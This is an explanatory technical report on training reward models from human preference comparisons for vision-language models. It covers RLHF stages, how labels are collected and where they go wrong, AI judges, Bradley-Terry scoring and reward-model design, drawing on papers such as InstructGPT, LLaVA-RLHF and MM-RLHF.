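# Human-preference reward models for training vision-language models

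## What a preference reward model is and where it sits in training

A preference reward model is a neural network that scores answers written by an AI model. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and record which is better, and the network is trained to give the better answer a higher score. Developers can then use the network's scores in place of human judgments to train an AI model. The AI model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this report, the AI models being trained are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text.

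Researchers developed the method on other tasks before applying it to vision-language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models, training them to continue stories in a given style and summarize articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summaries, using larger models and supervising the people who compared them more closely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) expanded the task to almost any request from OpenAI's customers and named the resulting models InstructGPT. *Aligning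 Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) then applied the method to images with LLaVA-RLHF, which the paper describes as the first vision-language model trained this way.

### How a vision-language model is built

LLaVA, the model behind LLaVA-RLHF, is a useful example because its design is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from two existing networks and a small piece that connects them (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

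The larger network is a language model, Vicuna. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by picking one of these tokens, appending it and repeating the process.

The other network is an image encoder, which Liu and colleagues took from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions. The encoder cuts a picture into small square patches and outputs one list of numbers per patch. At 336 by 336 pixels, the resolution of the larger LLaVA-RLHF model, patches 14 pixels wide make a 24-by-24 grid, so one photo becomes 576 vectors. Vicuna cannot use these vectors as they stand, since they differ in length from its word embeddings and come out of a separate training history. The connecting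 piece, a single matrix $W$, converts them:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the patch vectors, and $H_v$ the converted vectors, which have the same length as word embeddings. Vicuna takes the converted vectors and the question's tokens as one sequence and generates the answer.

Newer models use the same layout. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, a language model and, in place of the single matrix, a two-layer network that compresses each 2-by-2 block of image features into one token. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that in the previous Qwen generation, the patch vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". The context therefore contains both the picture and the words, but nothing in the design forces the next word to depend on the picture.

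### What supervised fine-tuning teaches

Joining the parts does not make them work together. Liu and colleagues trained the combination in two rounds. They first froze both networks and adjusted only $W$, on about 595,000 captioned pictures, so that the language model could reproduce the captions from the converted vectors. Then they let the language model change as well, and trained on 158,000 examples that each held a picture, an instruction and a good answer. Training on demonstrations like these is supervised fine-tuning. It raises the probability of the demonstrated answer, token by token:

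$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}, X_{a,<i})$$

Here, $X_a$ is the answer, $L$ is its length in tokens, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, $X_{a,<i}$ denotes the tokens before $x_i$, and $\theta$ denotes the trainable parameters. The objective covers only the answer, including where it stops. The model learns to respond to a question by answering it in the style of the demonstrations.

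A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those demonstrations. Liu and colleagues gave it captions and object coordinates for each photo and asked it to write questions and answers as if it could see the photo. Sun and colleagues point out that some of the answers contradicted the image and that automatic filters could not easily remove them, so they were used in training as if they were correct.

Imitation has weaknesses even when the demonstrations are sound. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. Sun and colleagues describe a further problem with images, adapting a point from John Schulman's 2023 lecture on RLHF in language models. The person writing a demonstration does not know what the model can detect in the picture. If the answer gives the title of a book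 on a distant shelf, but the encoder does not resolve the lettering, the model learns to supply a title anyway.

The result is hallucination, a statement in an answer that the image does not support. Sun and colleagues give the example of a photo of a riderless motorcycle parked at the roadside, with a question about the rider's gender. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. LLaVA-SFT+, a version trained on better demonstrations, answered that the rider was a man. LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained against a reward model, named no gender and mentioned that the motorcycle was parked. This was an improvement, but the answer still discussed what "the rider" might be and never stated that there was none. Earlier research on captions had mostly counted invented objects, while the definition here also includes wrong colors, counts, positions and settings.

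### The three stages of training from human feedback

RLHF keeps supervised fine-tuning as its first stage and adds two more. The table lists what went into each stage of InstructGPT and LLaVA-RLHF.

| Stage | InstructGPT | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on demonstrations | about 13,000 prompts | about 220,000 image examples |
| Fit a reward model to comparisons | rankings of 4 to 9 answers on each of about 33,000 prompts | 10,000 comparisons of two answers |
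| Train against the scores | about 31,000 prompts | about 72,000 image questions |

The reward model is trained on labelers' choices among several answers that the fine-tuned model writes to the same prompt. Labelers are paid to compare answers to prompts that someone else wrote, unlike users, who write their own prompts and want the answers. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for their 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents each.

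The reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a labeler is to prefer one answer to the other. Starting from a copy saves a lot of work because the network already handles language and, in LLaVA-RLHF, images, but the reward model can also keep the original model's defects. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, and they traced this to the poor match between image and text in the model they had built it from.

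In the last stage, the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, meaning the model being trained. It answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favor answers that score well, all without human labelers. A KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy departs from its starting model, keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained to score, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the process, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from the supervised models.

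On text, the two extra stages made a large difference. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had not gone through any of the three stages. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

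Some methods learn from preference comparisons without a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes RLHF from these direct methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) and its descendants, which adjust the policy on the comparisons themselves. Vision-language models are still commonly trained with supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning afterwards. *LoopVL* (2026), for example, reports 16.81 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by 0.006 billion tokens of reinforcement learning.

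### Why people compare answers instead of writing a scoring rule

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and the easiest kind to compute is a formula. A formula is enough for some questions about images. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) trains models with final-answer accuracy as the only reward, which works because a program can check the answers to its tasks.

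A request to describe a photo has no such answer. This difficulty predates language models. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a rough substitute tends to satisfy the formula without scrambling the egg well. People can still recognize a good result, however. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which they saw no obvious formula.

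Stiennon and colleagues compared learned reward models with ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by its overlap in wording with a reference summary. On pairs of summaries from the supervised model, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its agreement fell to about 50% on summaries from the model trained with human feedback, the better summaries that training was meant to produce. The learned reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on those, though that is also a modest figure. When the researchers selected summaries for high ROUGE, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected for the learned score.

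People can also grade each answer, but when Ziegler and colleagues tried this early on, they found that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained numbers, while experiments on artificial tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful. Collecting more demonstrations is another option, but it requires people who can produce the ideal answer, and choosing the better of two answers is easier. A comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice, so rejecting a description for one wrong color produces the same record as rejecting it for being dull.

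### Two meanings of "dense" feedback

"Dense feedback" can mean a score for every sampled answer, but in reinforcement learning it usually means a score for every part of an answer. The reward models of InstructGPT and LLaVA-RLHF give each answer a single score.

Coverage of every answer is the reason for having a reward model at all. Reinforcement learning consumes far more attempts than people can judge, and Christiano and colleagues obtained human feedback on less than 1% of their programs' interactions. The language work shows how far the judgments stretch:

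| Work | Human judgments | Answers scored while training the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | 5,000 choices of the best of four | 2 million |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | 1 million |
| Ouyang and colleagues | rankings on about 33,000 prompts | 256,000 |
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 comparisons | roughly 250,000 |

The reward model therefore turned thousands of human judgments into millions of scores in the 2019 style experiments, but it produced only about 25 scores per judgment in LLaVA-RLHF. In InstructGPT, it may not have produced more scores than there were human comparisons. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, which is about as many as the answers scored or more. The reward model's benefit there was speed, since it could score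 an answer as soon as the policy wrote it. The extra scores never contain extra human judgment, so if 5,000 choices taught the network something false, it repeats the error across 2 million answers.

The reward is sparse within a single answer. A language model generates one token at a time, and a dense reward would arrive at each token or at least each sentence. Ouyang and colleagues call their setup a "bandit environment": the policy receives a prompt, writes a response, gets one reward, and the episode ends. In LLaVA-RLHF, the reward model computes one score for the whole response from its last token. The KL penalty applies to every token, but it measures departure from the starting model and does not indicate whether a word is true.

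This leaves the training algorithm to work out which tokens deserved the score. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) discusses this difficulty under its usual name, the credit assignment problem. For example, one sample answer in Sun and colleagues' grading instructions correctly describes a brown dog lying under a yellow umbrella on a beach, with people in the background, but adds that the dog is near the water, and the photo shows no water. A low score for that answer penalizes the correct detail about the umbrella as much as the false one about the water. Training can separate the two only over many sampled answers, some with the false detail and some without.

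Sparse rewards have nonetheless worked well. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this partly to the fact that a human verdict on a complete text, though it comes only once, tends to be informative and accurate. A reward model trained on comparisons of whole outputs can also score their parts. Christiano and colleagues showed people entire clips, one to two seconds long, but their network predicted a reward for every time step and added these up to predict which clip a person would choose. The four language and image projects in the table instead used a single score at the end, and later work on vision-language models has gone back to scoring individual sentences and words.

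## Collecting human comparisons of answers about images

A reward model learns only what its comparisons contain, so what its score measures depends largely on how developers collect them. Developers choose the prompts, the models that answer them, the number of answers each labeler sees, and the instructions for picking the better one. Ouyang and colleagues made these choices for text in InstructGPT, and Sun and colleagues adapted them to images in LLaVA-RLHF. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set for *MM-RLHF*, with about 120,000 human comparisons of answers about images and videos.

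| | InstructGPT | LLaVA-RLHF | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | 80% customers, 20% labelers | GPT-4 | existing datasets |
| Source of answers | mostly the supervised models | the fine-tuned model | three or four unrelated models |
| Answers per prompt | 4 to 9 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Labelers | about 40 screened contractors | crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | over 50 annotators, 8 experts |
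| First priority | helpfulness | fewer hallucinations | none fixed |

### Whose prompts

OpenAI's customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. They had typed these prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, because they wanted an answer. Labelers wrote the other prompts because customers had rarely given the original GPT-3 plain instructions. The customers were an unusual group, since OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Labelers saw only the text of a prompt, not the product or situation behind it, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told them to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear.

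GPT-4, rather than users, wrote the prompts for LLaVA-RLHF. Sun and colleagues took them from 10,000 conversations that they had held out of LLaVA's training data. One prompt asks what benefits the sleeping environment provides for the cat in the photo, an answerable question, but one that few cat owners would ask.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues pooled more than 10 million questions from existing datasets and kept 29,997. Questions with short answers made up 84% of the image pool, so they raised the share of questions that call for long answers. They also sorted the images into 100 clusters by similarity and drew from every cluster, which brought in mathematics, medicine and electronics alongside everyday scenes. But they did not sample by resolution, and the dataset included few high-resolution images. The models they trained on the comparisons did not improve significantly on tests with high-resolution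 images, and the researchers suspect this gap in the data is why.

### Whose answers, and how many

Sun and colleagues removed the last answer from each conversation and sampled new ones from their fine-tuned model at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so it would write the same answer twice and labelers would have nothing to compare. Sampling from the fine-tuned model lets labelers judge the mistakes that model actually makes. But a mistake it makes every time will appear in both answers, so comparing them gives no information about that mistake.

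For MM-RLHF, four models answered each image question: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 72 billion parameters each. This gives labelers better and more varied answers to choose from. But according to *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the preferred answers often come from the stronger models, so a reward model can learn to recognize how those models write instead of checking the answer against the picture. Comparing two samples from the same model avoids this problem because they share a style.

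Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having labelers rank four to nine answers at once, since each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. The pairs overlap, so a labeler who misjudges one of nine answers can spoil all eight pairs that contain it. For Meta's chat models, *Llama 2* (2023) reports that labelers compared only two answers at a time, mainly to cover a greater diversity of prompts, and made over a million comparisons. Ranking probably makes more sense for images, since a labeler has to study the picture whether there are two answers to judge or four.

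MM-RLHF collects human rankings of four answers to each image or safety question and three answers to each video question. These rankings would give about 167,000 preference pairs if no two answers ever tied. The published total is about 120,000, which suggests that ties were common.

### Instructions to labelers

Labelers need a rule for cases where the more useful answer is also the less accurate one. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, then put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They say the second order reflects what they really care about, but they avoided it in training because it would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request.

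As a result, the InstructGPT reward model learned a different standard from the one the evaluators applied. If a useful answer contained a false statement and a less useful one did not, labelers could prefer the useful answer during training, and the policy was then rewarded for answers that evaluators would mark down. The mismatch did little visible harm to truthfulness. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Presumably false answers are usually unhelpful too, so the two standards agree on most pairs. They conflict on harmful requests. The trained models mostly complied with those, and when told to be toxic they were more toxic than GPT-3. The reward did little to discourage this because labelers had been judging whether the model did what the user asked.

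Sun and colleagues first ask workers which answer has fewer hallucinations. They ask which is more helpful or less incorrect only if the worker marks a tie. This order suits a project meant to reduce hallucination, but it is severe, because a single accurate sentence beats a full and useful answer with one wrong detail. Both questions also feed a single label, so the reward model's training data doesn't record whether an answer won on accuracy or on helpfulness. Sun and colleagues considered training a separate reward model for honesty but left it for later.

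The MM-RLHF protocol keeps the criteria apart for longer. Annotators rate each answer on three five-step scales:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the objects, their attributes and the relations between them match the image.
- **Helpfulness:** whether the answer follows the instruction and gives the user relevant information.
- **Ethics:** safety, privacy, fairness and avoidance of harm.

Annotators write a short reason for each score, then rank all the answers and justify the ranking. They are supposed to consider every criterion when ranking, but the guidelines don't order the criteria by importance. One annotator can therefore put a detailed answer with a wrong color above a plain correct one while another does the reverse, and both have followed the instructions. The separate scores show where the two annotators differed.

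### Ties

InstructGPT's labeling interface encouraged labelers to tie answers of similar quality. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs from training, so the reward model got no examples of two answers that should get the same score.

When answers to a question tied, annotators working for Zhang, Yu and colleagues created a new one for comparison. They wrote a correct answer if all the existing ones were bad, or put deliberate errors into a copy if they were equally good. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) distinguishes this method, which it calls construction, from ranking existing answers. Some datasets use only construction. Labelers for RLHF-V corrected the mistakes in a model's answers, while POVID's creators corrupted answers to produce bad ones.

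Constructing a pair by editing an answer guarantees that one answer is better than the other, and it makes questions usable even when no model can answer them. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that reward models learn the consistent differences between edited and original text, and then do poorly on unedited answers.

### What the labels cost

Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per comparison, which is very little. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an outside estimate that Meta's preference data for Llama 2 cost about $8 million, or somewhat under $8 per comparison. The two jobs differ, though, since Meta's comparisons covered long conversations with many turns.

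The low price limits how carefully a worker can look. To earn $9 an hour at 30 cents per comparison, a worker has to finish one every two minutes. In MM-RLHF, annotators averaged over eight minutes per long-answer question according to the main text, or six according to the appendix, though they had to assess four answers and write reasons. Even for two long descriptions, two minutes is short for checking every claim against the photo. At the MM-RLHF pace, the 9,575 long-answer image questions alone would take roughly 1,000 to 1,300 hours.

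Developers also save money by having each comparison labeled only once, as Ouyang and colleagues did for most of theirs. Their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second labeler would often have chosen differently. With only one label per comparison, developers can't tell which comparisons people would disagree on.

### How wrong labels arise

An example that Sun and colleagues wrote for their crowdworkers, using the question about the sleeping cat, shows how easily a label can be wrong. Response 1 describes a white cat on a black couch with its front paws tucked under its chest. Response 2 talks about the soft, enclosed couch and how cats like snug places. The label is "Response 1 has fewer hallucinations." But according to the explanation beneath it, Response 1 contains a hallucination, because the paws are in front of the chest and not under it, while Response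 2 is factual and also more helpful.

Most likely someone typed the wrong number. If the same mistake occurs in the training data, the reward model learns to prefer the answer with the false detail, and the label alone doesn't reveal the error. Here the written explanation reveals it, and the reasons that MM-RLHF annotators write make it possible to catch similar mistakes in training data. An error in the instructions can also do more damage than one in the data, because a worker who copies the label instead of reading the explanation may repeat the mistake on other pairs.

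The example also shows that a comparison can depend on a small detail, such as whether a cat's paws are under its chest or in front of it. Checking this takes a close look, and two careful people could disagree. In another example, showing a crowded street, Sun and colleagues fault Response 1 for mentioning an Apple store and parked vehicles, and Response 2 for an umbrella that nobody is holding. They mark Response 2 as better, apparently because it has one error rather than two. A worker who thought an invented umbrella was worse than a mislabeled shop could reasonably have chosen Response 1.

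Careless errors and shared habits affect the reward model differently. Suppose that careful labelers would prefer answer A with probability $p$, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels get flipped at random. The data then show A winning with probability

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives 0.82. The measured preference is weaker but still favors the same answer, and more data will make it easier to detect. More data does not help if the labelers share a bias. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, since they had asked labelers to reward epistemic humility. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

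Developers can screen labelers, check their work, or collect several labels and discard the conflicts. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates by having them rank answers and flag sensitive text, and looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers' own judgments, which selects for people who think like them. For MM-RLHF, eight experts checked the work periodically over two months and sent poor labels back to be redone. For the *Omni-Reward* test set, which spans text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students independently judge every pair by a written criterion. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, and then 15% because the preferences conflicted. Discarding conflicts makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it also removes close calls, which a reward model still has to score.

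### AI models as labelers

AI models can supply comparisons far more cheaply than people, and several datasets use them. For VLFeedback, a proprietary model judged answers sampled from a pool of 12 vision-language models. *RLAIF-V* (2024) describes a method that needs neither people nor proprietary models. It splits the judging task into smaller ones that a weaker open-source model can handle, because such a model gives poor feedback if it simply replaces the proprietary judge.

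An AI judge may make the same mistakes as the models it judges. Zhang, Yu and colleagues show a geometry question that asks for the length of a side but leaves out information needed to find it. Two models answered anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, ranked one of those wrong answers first. The human annotators noticed that the question had no solution. This example was hand-picked and used a 2024 judge, and newer judges agree more often with the human labels. On 170 test pairs from MM-RLHF, GPT-4o chose the human-preferred answer 58% of the time, GPT-5.2 68%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 82%.

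Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed an automatic pipeline around the known faults of AI judges:

1. They collect prompts that come with a reference answer, so that the judge does not have to solve the problem unaided.
2. For each prompt, they pick one of six models at random and sample several answers from it, which keeps the writing style constant within a pair.
3. GPT-5.2 scores the answers side by side on six criteria, including accuracy, helpfulness and completeness, and weights the criteria to suit the prompt.
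4. If every answer scores low, a proprietary model writes a better one with the reference in view. If every answer scores high, the original model answers again from a noisy copy of the image and tends to do worse.
5. GPT-5.2 scores each answer again on its own. A judge that sees a list can favor an answer for its place in the list, and scoring answers singly removes that bias.

A pair is kept only if both rounds of scoring put the same answer ahead. If $S^{l}$ is the side-by-side score and $S^{p}$ is the single score, answer $i$ beats answer $j$ when $S^{l}_i > S^{l}_j$ and $S^{p}_i > S^{p}_j$. The last step cut the data from 405,000 pairs to 337,000, but the reward model trained on the smaller set picked the right answer in 78.7% of test pairs, compared with 76.9% for the model trained on the larger set.

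Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared their data with existing datasets by training reward models on equal numbers of pairs from each and testing them on three public benchmarks. The figures are the percentages of test pairs in which the model scored the better answer higher.

| Training data | Labels from | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
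| MM-RLHF | people | 50,000 | 51.2 | 75.7 | 94.7 |
| DT2IT-MRM | GPT-5.2 | 50,000 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| RLAIF-V | open-source models | 83,000 | 77.9 | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| DT2IT-MRM | GPT-5.2 | 83,000 | 76.3 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| VLFeedback | a proprietary model | 317,000 | 63.4 | 74.9 | 81.8 |
| DT2IT-MRM | GPT-5.2 | 317,000 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 |

The reward model trained on human labels scores far higher on the benchmark drawn from MM-RLHF itself, but does no better than guessing on VL-RewardBench. It may have learned what those particular annotators like, or the styles of the four models that wrote both the training and the test answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It shows that a carefully built automatic set can beat a large human one on most of these tests, but not that GPT-5.2 labels better than people do, because the prompts, the answering models and the access to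 reference answers changed along with the labeler.

The tradeoff is narrower coverage, because the pipeline needs prompts with a reference answer. These are easy to find for charts and science questions but scarce for requests where people differ in what they want. For such requests, the pipeline uses GPT-5.2's preferences in place of users'. The full dataset still includes human judgments, in the form of 133,000 pairs converted from people's choices between generated images. Each pair has the two images as input and a sentence naming the better one as the preferred answer.

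Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried adding five public datasets, including MM-RLHF, to their own 470,000 pairs. Adding the raw data lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%. They then flipped labels that strongly conflicted with the judgments of a group of reward models, kept the pairs on which their own reward model agreed with the label, and had several AI models vote on the rest. With this cleaned data, overall accuracy rose to 80.5%, but accuracy on the MM-RLHF benchmark was lower than with the raw data (89.4% versus 92.9%). Such cleaning treats disagreement with existing models as a sign of error, so it may also remove human preferences that those models had not learned.

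## Training the reward model on the comparisons

Most reward models turn labelers' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a positive strength. It assumes that answer A beats answer B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength, so an answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. A network can output negative numbers, so developers treat its score $r$ as the logarithm of the strength. The strength is then $e^{r}$, which is always positive:

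$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second form. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

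Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ (including its image), a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the network scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first answer is 0.69. If the labeler did prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the labeler preferred the second answer, which had a predicted probability of 0.31, the loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$.

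The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability the network gave to the opposite label. That probability is 0.31 if the label agrees with the network and 0.69 if it disagrees, so the gradient is more than twice as large when they disagree. Wrong labels are therefore most harmful when the network had judged the pair correctly and with confidence, because such a pair produces a larger gradient than almost any other.

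When labelers disagree, the loss can't reach zero. If they prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2. In the earlier example, random labeling errors cut that share to 82%. The loss is then lowest at a difference of 1.5, so the policy gains less reward for writing the better answer.

Because the model gives each answer a single score, it also cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A Bradley-Terry model can fit a cycle only approximately, by giving the three answers similar scores. Cycles do occur in real judgments. To build a test set for *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) pooled about 94,000 human judgments of answers about videos into 57,998 preferences between answers, then deleted 22% of these preferences to remove every cycle. They attribute the cycles to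 disagreement among annotators.

### Scores have no fixed zero

Adding the same constant $c$ to both scores leaves the difference unchanged:

$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The constant added to both scores can differ from prompt to prompt, because labelers never compare answers about different pictures. If an answer about a chart scores 3 and an answer about a holiday photo scores 1, the first isn't necessarily better. However, doubling the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 raises the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer from 0.69 to 0.83, so the labels do determine the scale of the scores.

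Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) observed such offsets in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, where their reward model's average score differed between general questions, questions about documents and reasoning problems.

The reward model's scores have no natural zero, so for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant, chosen so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then means roughly "better than the average demonstration". But a single constant can't remove offsets that vary between prompts.

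In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger remedy, penalizing the squared sum of the two scores in each pair to pull their average toward zero. Accuracy generally fell as they increased the penalty, so they dropped it. Best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, doesn't need a common zero.

### The network

A reward model keeps all of the fine-tuned model except its output layer. At each token of the image, question and answer, the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. In LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues used a linear map to turn the last hidden state into the score:

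$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{last}} + b$$

Yang and colleagues built their reward model on Molmo2-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. A linear head added to it would need only 2,561 parameters.

Developers use the last token because each token's hidden state can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last can reflect the whole answer. Zang and colleagues instead averaged the hidden states of all tokens. The choice seems to matter little. In tests by Yang and colleagues, mean accuracy over six benchmarks was 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with averaging.

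Training usually changes the language model as well as the new layer, but it often leaves the image encoder alone. Zang and colleagues froze the encoder and the small network that connects it to the language model. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Chris and colleagues, 2025) froze only the encoder, to preserve what it had learned from a far larger collection of images. But training on comparisons can't improve a frozen encoder. If the encoder loses the lettering on a book's spine, adding more labels about misread titles won't recover it.

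### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all pairs into one dataset, so the reward model was updated up to eight separate times on the same answer. As a result, it overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training labels at the expense of new ones.

They solved this by processing all pairs from a prompt together. The network scores each of the nine answers once, and the loss averages over the pairs:

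$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers, and the sum covers every pair in the ranking. Averaging keeps a nine-answer ranking from counting six times as much as a four-answer one. Training also takes much less compute, because the network now scores each answer once instead of once for every pair it belongs to. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly, but going through the data more than once quickly led to overfitting again.

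### How large the reward model should be

Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted held-out labels better, but its training was less stable. This instability was also a problem for reinforcement learning, because the value model, which predicts the expected reward partway through an answer, starts as a copy of the reward model. Running two networks of that size would also have taken a lot of compute. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward model trained reliably at many learning rates and produced policies as strong as those from the larger one.

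That reward model also started from weights other than the policy's, in this case those of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets. Ouyang and colleagues used it mostly for historical reasons and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

The reward model's initial weights matter more when the inputs include images. Suppose two parked cars overlap in a photo and the policy's encoder represents them as one, so the policy writes "one car". A reward model that starts with the same weights receives the same representation, which doesn't show that the answer is wrong. Labelers can see both cars and will mark the answer down, but the reward model can't connect their judgment to the second car. At best, it learns to give lower scores to answers that contain counts.

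Sun and colleagues ran into this problem when their first reward model missed hallucinations. They then paired their 7-billion-parameter policy with a 13-billion-parameter reward model that takes images at 336 by 336 pixels instead of 256 by 256. To fit the policy, a copy of the initial policy, the reward model and an equally large value model on one GPU, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

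| Training of the 7B policy | LLaVA-Bench (general quality) | MMHal-Bench (hallucination) | MMBench (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| With a 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| With a 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |

Higher scores are better in every column. The larger reward model improved answers overall but did not reduce hallucination, the problem it was meant to address. The hallucination score rose, to 2.1, only when Sun and colleagues also gave the reward model captions of the picture. The 13-billion-parameter model had more capacity and sharper input, but it had learned from the same demonstrations as the policy, so it could still share errors that came from them.

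### Scoring directly

IXC-2.5-Reward (Zang et al.) and Skywork-VL Reward both have 7 billion parameters and use the plain design, which outputs a score without generating any text. They differ more in their training data than in their architectures.

The newly collected data for IXC-2.5-Reward paired a demonstration with an answer from the model being improved. GPT-4o picked out answers worse than the demonstration on general and document questions, and programs checked the answers to mathematics problems. Wang, Chris and colleagues used about 190,000 comparisons, 70% of them with images. These include GPT-4o's judgments, people's judgments of text answers, and science and mathematics comparisons labeled by people. When a preliminary reward model gave the preferred answer a low score, or one barely above the rejected answer's, they had GPT-4o write a new preferred answer. This widens the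 gap in quality, but the reward model could learn to favor GPT-4o's style instead of better answers.

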